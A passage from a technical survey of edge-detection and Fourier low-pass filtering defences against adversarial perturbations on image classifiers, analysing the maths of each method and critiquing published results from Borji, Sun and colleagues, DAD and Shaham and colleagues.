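This is a convolution with weights 1 and −1, so it multiplies each wave by a fixed gain. Let $x[n] = e^{i\omega n}$, where the frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/N$ runs from 0 for constant brightness to $\pi$ for a wave that repeats every two pixels. Then

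$$d[n] = e^{i\omega n} - e^{i\omega(n-1)} = (1 - e^{-i\omega})\,e^{i\omega n},$$

and the magnitude of the gain is

$$|1 - e^{-i\omega}| = |e^{i\omega/2} - e^{-i\omega/2}| = 2\,|\sin(\omega/2)|.$$

The gain is 0 for constant brightness, 1 for a wave six pixels long and 2 at the highest frequency. Waves longer than six pixels come out weaker, and shorter ones stronger.

Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves an image's derivatives unchanged, because they measure differences between neighbouring pixels. Turning the image into its negative reverses the derivatives' signs but keeps their sizes. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adding edge-detection neurons to a network cut its loss in performance on negatives of CIFAR-10 images from 60.5% to 1.6%, but somewhat reduced its performance on natural images. An attacker can change each pixel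 differently, rather than applying one rule to all of them as a negative does.

Taking image derivatives makes fine noise worse. If each pixel has independent noise of variance $s^2$, the difference between two neighbours has noise of variance $2s^2$, while the photograph's own variance usually shrinks. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, as in the earlier example, the photograph's variance falls from $\sigma^2$ to $0.1\sigma^2$, so the ratio of image variance to noise variance falls by a factor of 20.

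An attacker can do more damage than random noise. A perturbation that alternates between +8/255 and −8/255 from pixel to pixel changes the differences between neighbouring pixels by 16/255, the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. Where soft shading brightens by 2/255 per pixel, the differences then alternate between 18/255 and −14/255, and the shading is lost. A boundary where brightness jumps by 100/255 is better preserved, because its difference stays between 84/255 and 116/255.

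Differentiation alone therefore amplifies fine noise, and a threshold is what can remove that noise. Suppose a detector marks an edge wherever $|d| > T$. A perturbation with budget $\epsilon$ changes each difference by at most $2\epsilon$, so no attack can alter the decision at a pixel where

$$|d| > T + 2\epsilon \quad \text{or} \quad |d| < T - 2\epsilon.$$

With $T$ at 50/255 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker can switch an edge on or off if its difference is between 34/255 and 66/255. Differences outside that range are safe. At a budget of 25/255, which one of the experiments below uses, the vulnerable range is 0 to 100/255. Whether the defence holds then depends on how many of a picture's differences lie in that range, and on whether switching those edges changes the label.

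### Sobel, Laplacian and Canny

The Sobel operator combines differencing in one direction with smoothing in the other. It uses two sets of weights:

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two results at a pixel, then $\sqrt{G_1^2 + G_2^2}$ is the strength of the edge there, and the angle of the vector $(G_1, G_2)$ is the direction in which brightness changes fastest.

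The gain of $S_1$ has magnitude $8\,|\sin\omega_1|\cos^2(\omega_2/2)$, where $\omega_1$ is the horizontal frequency and $\omega_2$ the vertical one. It is zero for the finest vertical stripes, because pixels two columns apart have the same value. The Sobel operator therefore does not respond to the alternating perturbation, but an attacker can make the stripes twice as wide. Columns of +8, +8, −8 and −8, in units of 1/255, give a response of 64/255 at every pixel. A vertical boundary with a step of 100/255 gives 400/255, so the perturbation is again 16% as strong as the boundary.

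More smoothing does not improve that worst case. If a derivative filter's positive weights all lie on one side of the pixel and its negative weights, equal in total magnitude, all lie on the other, a step of height $s$ produces a response of $s$ times the sum of the positive weights. The worst perturbation produces $\epsilon$ times the sum of all the weights' absolute values, which equals $2\epsilon$ times the sum of the positive weights. The ratio is therefore $2\epsilon/s$ however wide the filter. Smoothing does reduce random noise, whose standard deviation relative to the step response is about 39% lower with $S_1$ than with the first difference. Wider smoothing also restricts an attacker, because the worst patterns for neighbouring pixels start to conflict and one perturbation cannot contain them all.

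The Laplacian measures how far a pixel differs from its four nearest neighbours:

$$x[n_1{+}1,n_2] + x[n_1{-}1,n_2] + x[n_1,n_2{+}1] + x[n_1,n_2{-}1] - 4x[n_1,n_2].$$

The Laplacian's gain has magnitude $4\sin^2(\omega_1/2) + 4\sin^2(\omega_2/2)$, which reaches 8 on the finest checkerboard. The Laplacian also multiplies the variance of white noise by 20. A checkerboard perturbation of 8/255 produces a response of 64/255, while a straight boundary of height 100/255 produces a response of 100/255, so the Laplacian is much more sensitive to such perturbations than the Sobel operator unless the image is smoothed first.

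An edge may mark a change in depth, surface orientation, material or lighting, as *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) explains, so an edge map contains more than the outlines of objects. The Canny detector, the standard way to compute one, works in five steps:

1. Smooth the image with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average whose weights fall off with distance.
2. Apply the Sobel operator to find the strength and direction of the gradient at each pixel.
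3. Keep a pixel only if its gradient is the strongest along that direction. This step, non-maximum suppression, thins broad edges to lines.
4. Compare the surviving pixels with two thresholds. Those above the upper one are strong, those between the two are weak, and the rest are discarded.
5. Keep the strong pixels, and keep weak pixels only if they connect to a strong one. This is called hysteresis.

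The result is a binary map that marks each pixel as edge or non-edge. Hysteresis helps preserve faint parts of a long boundary, but it can also magnify a perturbation. Pushing one pixel over the upper threshold can add a whole chain of weak pixels to the map, and pushing the only strong pixel below that threshold can delete the chain.

A binary output also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack makes no progress even when a harmful perturbation exists.

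### Two other kinds of derivative

An image derivative is different from the similarly named gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which attackers use. Researchers often display this gradient as a picture, but it depends on the network's weights and the true label, whereas a derivative image depends only on the photograph.

The other is the derivative of the network's target. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) trains a network to match both the correct outputs and the rates at which those outputs should change as the pictured scene changes. The images have 1,681 pixels but vary in only six ways. Despite the paper's title, the network does not classify derivative images, so any robustness that comes from this training is not evidence for a derivative filter.

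### Edge maps as the classifier's input

In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) proposed using edge maps as a defence because they barely change under small perturbations. The experiments used Canny edges on nine datasets and Sobel edges on a tenth.

The edge-only model receives only an edge map. Borji attacked it by perturbing the map and, separately, by computing the map from an attacked photograph. The image-plus-edge model receives the photograph with its edge map as an additional channel, and the attack perturbs both. With redetection, the defender discards the perturbed edge channel and computes a new one from the attacked photograph. Borji also applied redetection during adversarial training, and this full model gave the best results on CIFAR-10 under attack. The attack in the table is PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255.

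| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only, map attacked directly | 49.0 | 7.1 | 53.7 | 31.5 |
| Edges only, map from attacked image | 49.0 | 25.9 | 53.7 | 27.4 |
| Image only | 88.7 | 1.8 | 80.7 | 45.0 |
| Image plus edges | 86.0 | 1.9 | 78.8 | 42.9 |
| Image plus edges, redetected at test time | 86.0 | 30.6 | 78.8 | 50.4 |
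| Full model, redetected in training and test | – | – | 83.4 | 66.1 |

Replacing photographs with edge maps reduced clean accuracy from 88.7% to 49.0%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. A digit is little more than its outline, while a small photograph of an animal loses its colour and texture but keeps the background clutter. Results on other datasets fit this explanation. Edge maps reduced accuracy by less than two points on traffic signs, but from 53.1% to 13.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

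However, the 40-point loss on CIFAR-10 comes from other steps in making the edge maps, not from differentiation itself. Borji converted the photographs to grey before computing the edges, which removed colour. The Canny detector then made the edges binary, which removed their strength and sign. A signed first difference loses far less, because adding up the differences from the first pixel of a row recovers the rest.

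Training may also have favoured the photographs. For CIFAR-10, Borji took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for ten passes through the training set. It had learned its early filters from colour photographs, which look very different from black-and-white edge maps. The MNIST network learned from scratch, so it didn't have this disadvantage. In another of Borji's experiments, which used a different network and a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.9% with edges and 77.4% with photographs, a gap of only 9.5 points.

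The accuracy of the ordinary edge-only model fell from 49.0% to 25.9% when its edge maps came from photographs attacked at 8/255, and to 25.3% at 32/255. On traffic signs it fell from 93.8% to 50.1% and then to 45.9%. This is odd, because if the perturbation had caused most of the initial drop, one four times as large should have done much more harm. The recomputed edge maps may have differed from the training maps in some other way, for example in how their pixel values were scaled.

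### Why redetection looked so effective

In the table, the full model scores 21 points higher under attack than a model adversarially trained on images alone. Borji suggests that the edge map works like a checksum, letting the network rely on freshly computed edges when the other channels are misleading.

That comparison favours the defence because the attack treats the edge map as a separate input that the attacker may perturb freely, and the defender then discards that part of the perturbation by redetecting the edges. Without redetection at test time, the full model's accuracy was 15.5%, so much of the attack's effect evidently came through the edge channel. An attacker who knew about redetection would perturb only the photograph and account for how its edges change.

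Borji zeroed one channel at a time, and the results partly support the checksum explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, the full model trained against PGD at 64/255 scored 76.0% with edges alone and 44.7% with the image alone. When trained at 8/255, it scored 24.6% with edges alone and 71.7% with the image alone. The network relied on edges only when it trained against large perturbations.

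The CIFAR-10 advantage also shrank when Borji added edges to two published recipes for faster adversarial training. With free adversarial training, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 44.9% for images alone and 45.2% for the full model. With fast adversarial training, the averages were 38.1% and 41.6%, but the full model's three runs ranged from 26.5% to 65.6%, so the 3.5-point difference means little. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 0% to 82.3% at a budget of 0.3, although the attack could again waste effort on an edge channel.

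Borji's averages over ten datasets, which show a 28.76% improvement against PGD, include some results that look like failed attacks. On photographs of dogs and cats, the full model trained against FGSM at 32/255 classified 81.2% of clean images correctly and 99.8% of attacked ones, although an attack should make images harder to classify. The image-only model scored 81.9% and 98.5%. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the networks may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

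Borji's other tests are inconclusive. Redetection resisted Carlini-Wagner and another minimal-perturbation attack on MNIST, but such attacks are easy to disrupt. Borji also computed perturbations on substitute networks that imitated the defended ones. The substitutes for Tiny ImageNet classified less than 1% of clean images correctly, so perturbations that fooled them provide little evidence about the real classifier.

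### Painting the picture back in

Borji's second defence is meant to restore what the edge map discards. It uses pix2pix, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learned to turn edge maps back into images. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Borji then trained a classifier on the generated images. At test time, the system computes the edges of the incoming image, generates a new image from them, and classifies the new image.

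On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this defence matched the ordinary classifier on clean images and was much more robust to FGSM and PGD. Training the GAN on edge maps from attacked images as well helped further. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of icons, the generated pictures were poor. The defence was less accurate than the ordinary classifier on clean images there, but it still did better under attack, especially at large perturbation budgets.

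The generator can supply plausible colour and texture, but it cannot recover the original colours if the edge map does not determine them. Mistakes in the edges also carry over into the generated picture. Borji argues that an attack on the GAN is perhaps infeasible because the picture would look wrong. A person would probably notice that, but the classifier receives the picture either way.

### Attacks through the edge detector

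Borji replaced Canny with HED, a neural-network edge detector with usable gradients, to test an attacker who knows that the classifier relies on edges. A classifier trained on HED edges was 79.3% accurate on 500 clean images from ten ImageNet classes. Only five steps of PGD at 8/255, with gradients computed through both the detector and the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0.3%.

Borji then gave the same attacked images to a classifier trained on Canny edges, and its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 54.8%. Borji reads this as evidence that Canny is robust, but accuracy fell this far even though the attacker had optimised against a different detector and classifier. In a second experiment, on MNIST, Borji trained a network to imitate Canny, attacked the imitation, and again found that the perturbations transferred poorly. Neither attack used the real detector's output while searching for a perturbation.

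*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (Cosgrove and Yuille, 2019) had already shown that HED can fail badly under attack. On 200 photographs, an attack that tried to swap edges and non-edges lowered HED's F-score from 0.775 to 0.445 at 4/255 and to 0.312 at 16/255. The F-score combines the share of detected edges that are real with the share of real edges that are detected.

High-contrast edges mostly survived the attacks, as expected from the threshold calculation. The attacks were better at removing boundaries that need context to detect, such as the line between a mountain and the sky, and more effective against HED's deeper layers than against its first outputs. A learned detector can respond strongly to a small change because it combines evidence from a wide area. The attacks also raised the average absolute Laplacian of the photographs from 37.2 to between 45.4 and 50.6, so they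 added fine detail.

Perturbations aimed at edges also transfer to ordinary classifiers. At 16/255, one of Cosgrove and Yuille's attacks reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 on ImageNet from 71.3% to 14.3%. This is partly because HED starts from VGG-16's weights, but accuracy also fell by 40 points for ResNet-18 and 34 for ResNet-152. Shuffling the pixels of the perturbation removed the effect. Edges therefore matter even to classifiers that receive whole photographs, but exploiting them well requires a computed perturbation. Warnecke and Rieck found it difficult to achieve high success rates by simply subtracting Sobel edges.

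Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) put Canny to a stronger test in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*. Their EdgeNetRob trains a classifier on edge maps alone, and EdgeGANRob uses a GAN to fill in colour and texture before classification. An earlier version appeared in 2019 as *Shape Features Improve General Model Robustness*.

They attacked the whole system with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real Canny detector on the image, but when it needs a gradient it uses that of a similar smooth function. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 25/255, the choice of edge detector made a large difference:

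| Edge detector, Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCF, a neural network | 90.15 | 3.37 | 0.18 |
| Canny | 88.32 | 54.07 | 39.99 |
| Robust Canny | 87.00 | 78.53 | 76.75 |

Standard Canny lost more than half its accuracy, which contradicts the claim that edge maps hardly change under attack. It still did far better than the learned detector, so thresholds on local contrast provide some protection, at least for clothing photographed against a plain background.

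Robust Canny sets every gradient below a level $\alpha$ to zero before non-maximum suppression. Sun and colleagues credit this step for the improvement, but on its own it should do little. Pixels with such weak gradients would normally fail the lower threshold later anyway, so the final edge map changes mainly if $\alpha$ is above that threshold. The improvement may come from stricter thresholds overall. Sun and colleagues also report that heavier smoothing and higher thresholds increase robustness but lower clean accuracy. Alternatively, the mask could be removing gradients that the attack needs. The edge classifiers also outperformed adversarial training under a gradient-free attack, which is some evidence against this explanation, though the small changes such an attack tries may leave a binary edge map unchanged.

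On photographs, Robust Canny alone lost too much information. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.85%, compared with 91.89% for an ordinary classifier, and accuracy under PGD was 36.31%. Edges from a small trained network raised clean accuracy to 87.11%, but accuracy under attack was only 0.82%. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the classifier both kinds of edges for CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. The next table compares the results with adversarial training, listing clean accuracy first and then accuracy under 40 steps of PGD.

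| Dataset and budget | Ordinary (%) | Adversarial training (%) | EdgeNetRob (%) | EdgeGANRob (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 25/255 | 92.88 / 0.48 | 86.99 / 72.62 | 87.00 / 76.75 | 87.14 / 72.69 |
| CelebA (faces), 8/255 | 98.30 / 0.00 | 92.75 / 81.31 | 94.51 / 82.81 | 95.88 / 84.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.89 / 0.00 | 76.50 / 44.15 | 79.21 / 33.08 | 76.25 / 37.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 58.55 / 0.00 | 48.10 / 22.31 | 48.20 / 19.53 | 44.30 / 13.55 |
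| ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.40 / 0.00 | 55.45 / 30.20 | 64.13 / 22.73 | – |

Edges match or beat adversarial training on clothing and faces, where outlines are clear. They give less protection on the three more varied datasets. EdgeNetRob has the higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but an attack can exploit the same learned edges that help on clean images. The GAN improves clean accuracy on clothing and faces and lowers it on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, much as in Borji's experiments.

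The true robustness on photographs may be lower still. When the attack on CIFAR-10 went from 10 steps to 40, EdgeNetRob's accuracy fell from 45.26% to 33.08%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only from 45.80% to 44.15%. On ImageNet, EdgeNetRob's accuracy fell from 31.23% to 22.73%. Because the stronger attacks lowered EdgeNetRob's accuracy this much, even they probably did not find the worst perturbations.

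### Edges in the gradients of robust networks

Resistance to attacks is linked to edges even in networks that receive unfiltered photographs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared the loss gradient at each pixel with the edge strength there, measured with Sobel filters. They correlated the logarithms of the two quantities and averaged the correlation over 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

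An ordinary vision transformer was most sensitive in flat regions (the correlation was −0.44), while an adversarially trained one was most sensitive at edges (+0.57). This fits the threshold calculation, because a change of 8/255 is large compared with the contrast in a flat region but small compared with the contrast at a strong boundary.

Edge-aligned gradients could be a by-product of robustness rather than a cause of it. To test this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network on clean photographs with an added penalty whenever the gradient of a class score did not line up with the image's edges. The network scored 76.80% on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 84.19% and 0% for an ordinary network and 77.20% and 56.16% for an adversarially trained one. The attacks had full access to the network. The result supports a causal role for edge alignment in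 robustness.

Alignment seems to be only part of the explanation. Penalising the size of the loss gradient, without using edges, gave 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two other ways of aligning gradients with edges, one using the loss gradient and the other a map of the most influential pixels, did not work well.

None of this implies that a derivative filter would make a network robust. If the classifier receives $d = Dx$, where $D$ is the matrix that takes first differences, the chain rule gives

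$$\nabla_x L = D^{\mathsf{T}}\, \nabla_d L.$$

The transpose $D^{\mathsf{T}}$ also has a gain of magnitude $2|\sin(\omega/2)|$, so unless training compensates, a derivative filter strengthens the fine, noisy part of the loss gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observed noisy gradients in vulnerable networks.

*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) proposes training on edge features and then retraining on edges combined with clean and noisy images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) leaves the input unchanged and trains a network to imitate another that was trained on event data, which records changes in brightness and so emphasises moving edges.

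The resulting network resisted adversarial attacks better than controls whose teachers had learned from colour, grey or black-and-white images. The black-and-white control separates the effect of edges from the absence of colour, which Borji's comparison could not do. The network did better than the baseline on Canny edge maps, but was still less accurate on them than on ordinary photographs.

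## Fourier filtering

A low-pass filter does the opposite of a derivative filter. Averaging two neighbouring pixels has a gain of magnitude $|\cos(\omega/2)|$, and taking half their difference has a gain of magnitude $|\sin(\omega/2)|$. Because

$$\cos^2(\omega/2) + \sin^2(\omega/2) = 1,$$

the energy that one operation removes at any frequency is exactly the energy that the other retains. For a wave three pixels long, the average retains a quarter of the energy and the half-difference retains three quarters.

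If perturbations occupy high frequencies, a low-pass filter weakens them relative to the picture and differentiation strengthens them. The reverse is true if they occupy low frequencies, so no single assumption about where the noise lies can justify both filters. The case for Fourier filtering depends on perturbations occupying high frequencies, which their measured spectra support only in part.

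### Masks and ringing

A Fourier filter processes each colour channel separately:

1. Compute the two-dimensional DFT of the channel.
2. Multiply each coefficient by the value of a mask $M$ at that frequency, usually a number between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the inverse DFT to return to pixel values.

The mask is just a table of gains. A sharp circular mask has the values

$$M[k_1,k_2] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sqrt{k_1^2 + k_2^2} \le r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

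where $k_1$ and $k_2$ count cycles across the image, with negative values for waves running the other way, and the radius $r$ is the cut-off. A smooth mask falls gradually instead. A common choice is the Gaussian $M[k_1,k_2] = e^{-(k_1^2+k_2^2)/(2s^2)}$, which on an $N \times N$ image has the same effect as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $N/(2\pi s)$ pixels.

Both masks blur the picture, but the sharp one also adds ripples beside strong edges, an effect called ringing. The eight-pixel row from the earlier example, four pixels at 0.2 followed by four at 0.8, shows the difference. In the table, the sharp mask keeps only the constant term and the slowest wave, while the smooth one replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The row wraps round, so it has a second edge where its ends meet.

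| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sharp mask | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Smooth filter | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The two filters soften the edge equally, but the sharp mask also makes the dark side too dark and the bright side too bright. The sharp mask's convolution kernel has some negative weights, so a bright region subtracts from nearby dark pixels. The smooth filter's weights are all positive and sum to one, so each output is a weighted average of the inputs and cannot fall outside their range.

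Raising the cut-off narrows the ripples but hardly lowers them. Beside a long straight edge, the overshoot stays at about 9% of the step until the cut-off approaches the highest frequency. For a step of 100/255, that is about 9/255, slightly more than the usual attack budget of 8/255. Unlike an attack, the ripples aren't chosen to fool the classifier, but training on unfiltered photographs doesn't prepare it for them.

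Negative weights can also increase a perturbation's L-infinity norm, the largest change to a single pixel. This can happen even when the mask's gains are at most 1, which prevents the L2 norm from increasing. In the eight-pixel example, the absolute values of the sharp mask's weights sum to 1.46, so a perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel can change a pixel by almost 12/255 after filtering. The smooth filter cannot increase the L-infinity norm.

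The trade-off is that the smooth filter separates frequencies less cleanly. Its gains at $k = 1$, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 and 0, so it weakens the slow wave that carries most of the picture and still lets through some of the fine detail.

### One mask for every photograph

In 2018, Shaham and colleagues tested low-pass filtering on 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 adversarial attack and defence competition. They multiplied the Fourier coefficients of each colour channel by a circular mask of radius 65, then classified the filtered images with the public Inception v3 and v4 networks, without retraining either.

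The effect of a radius of 65 depends on the image size. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes the competition's data as a development set of 1,000 images and a test set of 5,000, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the size of the test images as 299 × 299 pixels. The 1,000 images very probably have the same size, which is also the standard input size for Inception v3. The mask then keeps

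$$\frac{\pi \times 65^2}{299^2} \approx \frac{13{,}273}{89{,}401} \approx 15\%$$

of the coefficients, and removes every wave shorter than about 4.6 pixels. If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly over all frequencies, 15% of the energy would remain, but 39% of the L2 norm.

Shaham and colleagues compared this filter with five others. JPEG compression divides the picture into 8 × 8 blocks, computes the DCT of each, divides every coefficient by a constant and rounds the result, which sets many high-frequency coefficients to zero. Wavelet soft-thresholding describes the picture with short waves at particular places and shrinks every coefficient $c$ towards zero by a fixed amount $t$:

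$$\eta(c) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\max(0, |c| - t).$$

A simpler wavelet method keeps a coarse version of the picture with a quarter of the pixels and enlarges it again. Principal component analysis (PCA) rebuilds the picture from the patterns that account for most of its variation, over whole rows or small patches.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Inception v3 | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.6 | 96.7 |
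| Wavelet soft-thresholding | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Coarse wavelet version | 90.1 | 93.3 |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| Low-pass Fourier filter, radius 65 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| PCA on rows | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| PCA on patches | 73.0 | 81.1 |

The low-pass filter raised Inception v3's error rate on clean images from 4.4% to 14.5%. Some of that increase may come from ringing, which occurs when a filter's mask has a sharp edge. Shaham and colleagues' general description calls the mask a "bump function", which suggests a smooth edge, but their technical details give a circle, which suggests a sharp one.

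JPEG and soft-thresholding probably do better because they take account of a coefficient's size. A fixed mask removes the fine detail of a strong edge along with the grain of a flat wall. Soft-thresholding with $t = 0.1$ removes a noise coefficient of 0.05 but only reduces an edge coefficient from 0.65 to 0.55. However, a perturbation can survive if it is added to a large coefficient. If an attacker adds 0.05 to the edge coefficient, the output rises by the full 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.60.

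Shaham and colleagues report accuracy on attacked images only as plotted curves. They used FGSM and its iterative version, with budgets from 0.005 to 0.09, and Carlini-Wagner perturbations with $\kappa = 0$, which they multiplied by a constant to strengthen them.

In the black-box test, Inception v4 classified images whose perturbations had been computed on Inception v3. Perturbations with an L2 norm below 8% of the image's reduced accuracy only modestly, which left little accuracy for the filters to recover. For larger perturbations, JPEG helped against both forms of FGSM, and soft-thresholding helped against iterative FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. The low-pass filter did not perform well against any attack.

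When the attacker had Inception v3's gradients but did not know about the filter, JPEG mostly matched or beat the other methods, although soft-thresholding and PCA on patches did better against large FGSM perturbations. This test favours all the filters because Shaham and colleagues chose each filter's settings, including the radius of 65, to give the best results under these same conditions, and they mention no separate images for tuning.

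The defences were also tested against two defence-aware attacks, each a single FGSM step. In the filtered gradient attack, the attacker computes the loss gradient on the original image, filters that gradient and moves each pixel according to the sign of the result. In the BPDA attack, the attacker computes the gradient on the filtered image and treats the filter as if it changed nothing. JPEG gave the best protection against both.

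Neither attack is a strong test of a Fourier filter. The filter is linear, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient by evaluating the loss gradient on the filtered image and then filtering the result. Each attack does only one of these two things. Taking the sign also introduces abrupt jumps into a smooth gradient, which puts back some of the high frequencies that the filter will remove. For these reasons, and because the attacks take only one step, the resulting accuracies are loose upper bounds on the accuracy the filters would achieve against a capable attacker.

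### A separate cut-off for each image

A single filter radius cannot suit every picture, since some objects are recognisable from a few low frequencies and others need fine detail. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty addressed this in *DAD* (2022), a defence for classifiers whose training data is unavailable. A detector first labels each image as clean or adversarial. Images labelled clean go straight to the classifier, and each of the others first goes through a low-pass filter with a cut-off chosen for that image.

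The search for the cut-off starts at a radius of 2 and rises in steps of 2 to at most 16. At each radius, the algorithm computes two scores:

- The first is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the filtered image and the image that arrived. SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, and here it stands for how much useful content remains.
- The second estimates how much of the perturbation has passed. The classifier labels the filtered image ten times with dropout, which switches off random units in the network. The score is the share of those ten labels that match the label of the unfiltered image.

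The search continues while the first score exceeds the second, and the algorithm uses the last radius that met this condition. This rule is based on the assumption that once the filtered picture reliably receives the same label as the attacked one, the perturbation determines the classifier's output.

*DAD*'s main result is for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 0% to 37.37%, while clean accuracy falls only from 93.07% to 93.05%. Its supplement gives less favourable figures for clean images under two other attacks.

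| Accuracy (%), ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, filter applied to every image | Attacked, detector and filter | Clean, detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.45 | 39.39 | 36.38 | 89.01 |
| Iterative FGSM | 5.90 | 38.49 | 35.44 | 85.49 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 40.25 | 37.37 | 93.05 |

In all of these tests, Nayak and colleagues computed the perturbations on the bare classifier, as an attacker unaware of the filter would, and then passed the attacked images to the detector. Their paper compares the 37.37% with AutoAttack results of 38.5% to 54.4% for networks trained to be robust. Those networks have no transform, so attacking them directly tests the whole defence, whereas the same attack on *DAD* ignores the detector and the filter. An attacker who made the image look clean to the detector would bypass the filter and face only the classifier, whose accuracy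 under attack is 0%.

Clean accuracy differs between rows, even though the clean images are the same, because Nayak and colleagues adapt the detector to a mixture of the test images and their attacked versions. They first train it on a different dataset, using the classifier's logits as input, and then adjust it to the mixture without labels. The defence needs no training data, but in these experiments it needed a large batch of images altered by the same attack it was then tested against.

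False alarms account for the lost accuracy. The detector wrongly flagged 4.63% of clean images in the PGD experiment, and clean accuracy fell by 4.06 points. For iterative FGSM the figures were 9.15% and 7.58 points, and for AutoAttack 0.04% and 0.02 points. In the first two cases, more than four in five false alarms led to the loss of a correct answer.

*DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) explains that the algorithm essentially finds the largest radius at which the classifier's label differs from its original label. The new label may be right if the original was wrong, but it must be wrong if the original was right. The filter therefore fails the defender's first condition, that a clean image should come through nearly unchanged, and the loss of clean accuracy is small only because of the detector.

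This also affects how to interpret the 40% for filtered images, because knowing that an image is adversarial rules out the label it received, and a random guess among the other nine classes would be right about 11% of the time. The filter does much better than that, but it is unclear how much better it does than taking the classifier's second choice, because *DAD* compares the chosen radius only with other radii.

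Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, choosing a separate radius for each image gave 40.25%, compared with 24.82% for a random radius and 22.37% for a fixed radius of 4. Nayak and colleagues picked 4 because their algorithm selected it most often across datasets and attacks, but it keeps only about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image's coefficients. A larger fixed radius might remove much of the advantage of choosing one per image, though they report results for no other fixed radius. On MNIST, the fixed radius of 4 did better than a separate radius per image, with 48.76% against 45.81%.

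*DAD++* reduces the harm from false alarms by filtering every image but setting a minimum cut-off, equal to the image width multiplied by the detector's probability that the image is clean. For a 32-pixel image, a probability of 0.9 gives a minimum of about 28, which leaves the image almost unchanged, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 3. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, this raised clean accuracy from 63.05% to 70.97% in the PGD experiment but lowered accuracy under attack from 30.60% to 28.93%. Clean accuracy without a defence was 75.33%.

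The loss of clean accuracy still depends on the mix of clean and attacked images. In the AutoAttack experiment on a bird test set, clean accuracy fell from 74.00% to 67.37% when there were two clean images for every attacked one, but by less than a point when the ratio was reversed. The larger drop is more relevant because most real systems would receive far more clean images than attacked ones.

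### A mask learned from the object

Another way to choose a mask is to measure the frequency content of the objects to be detected. In *Can object-specific frequency information from labeled data improve a CNN's robustness*, Mertzanis, Tömen and colleagues tried this with YOLOv5, a network that they used to draw boxes around wheat heads in photographs. They calculated the average frequency content inside the labelled boxes and built a band-pass mask around it to remove higher and lower frequencies.

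The study compared three systems: an ordinary network, the same network behind a Gaussian low-pass filter, and a second network trained and tested on images filtered with an object-specific mask. On clean photographs, both filtered systems usually did worse than the ordinary network. On noisy photographs, both did better, but the mask was hardly better than the Gaussian filter, even though it took about an hour to build and its network had been retrained. Against low-frequency noise, the masked network did worse than the ordinary one.

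One likely reason is that a rectangular box around a wheat head also contains background, which affects the average.

Mertzanis and colleagues used random noise, generated without reference to the network, as their "attacks", so the experiment does not test adversarial robustness, despite the paper's title. They acknowledge that the noise resembles the effects of faulty equipment more than an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that robustness to such noise barely carries over to perturbations computed to fool a network.

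### Filtering feature maps

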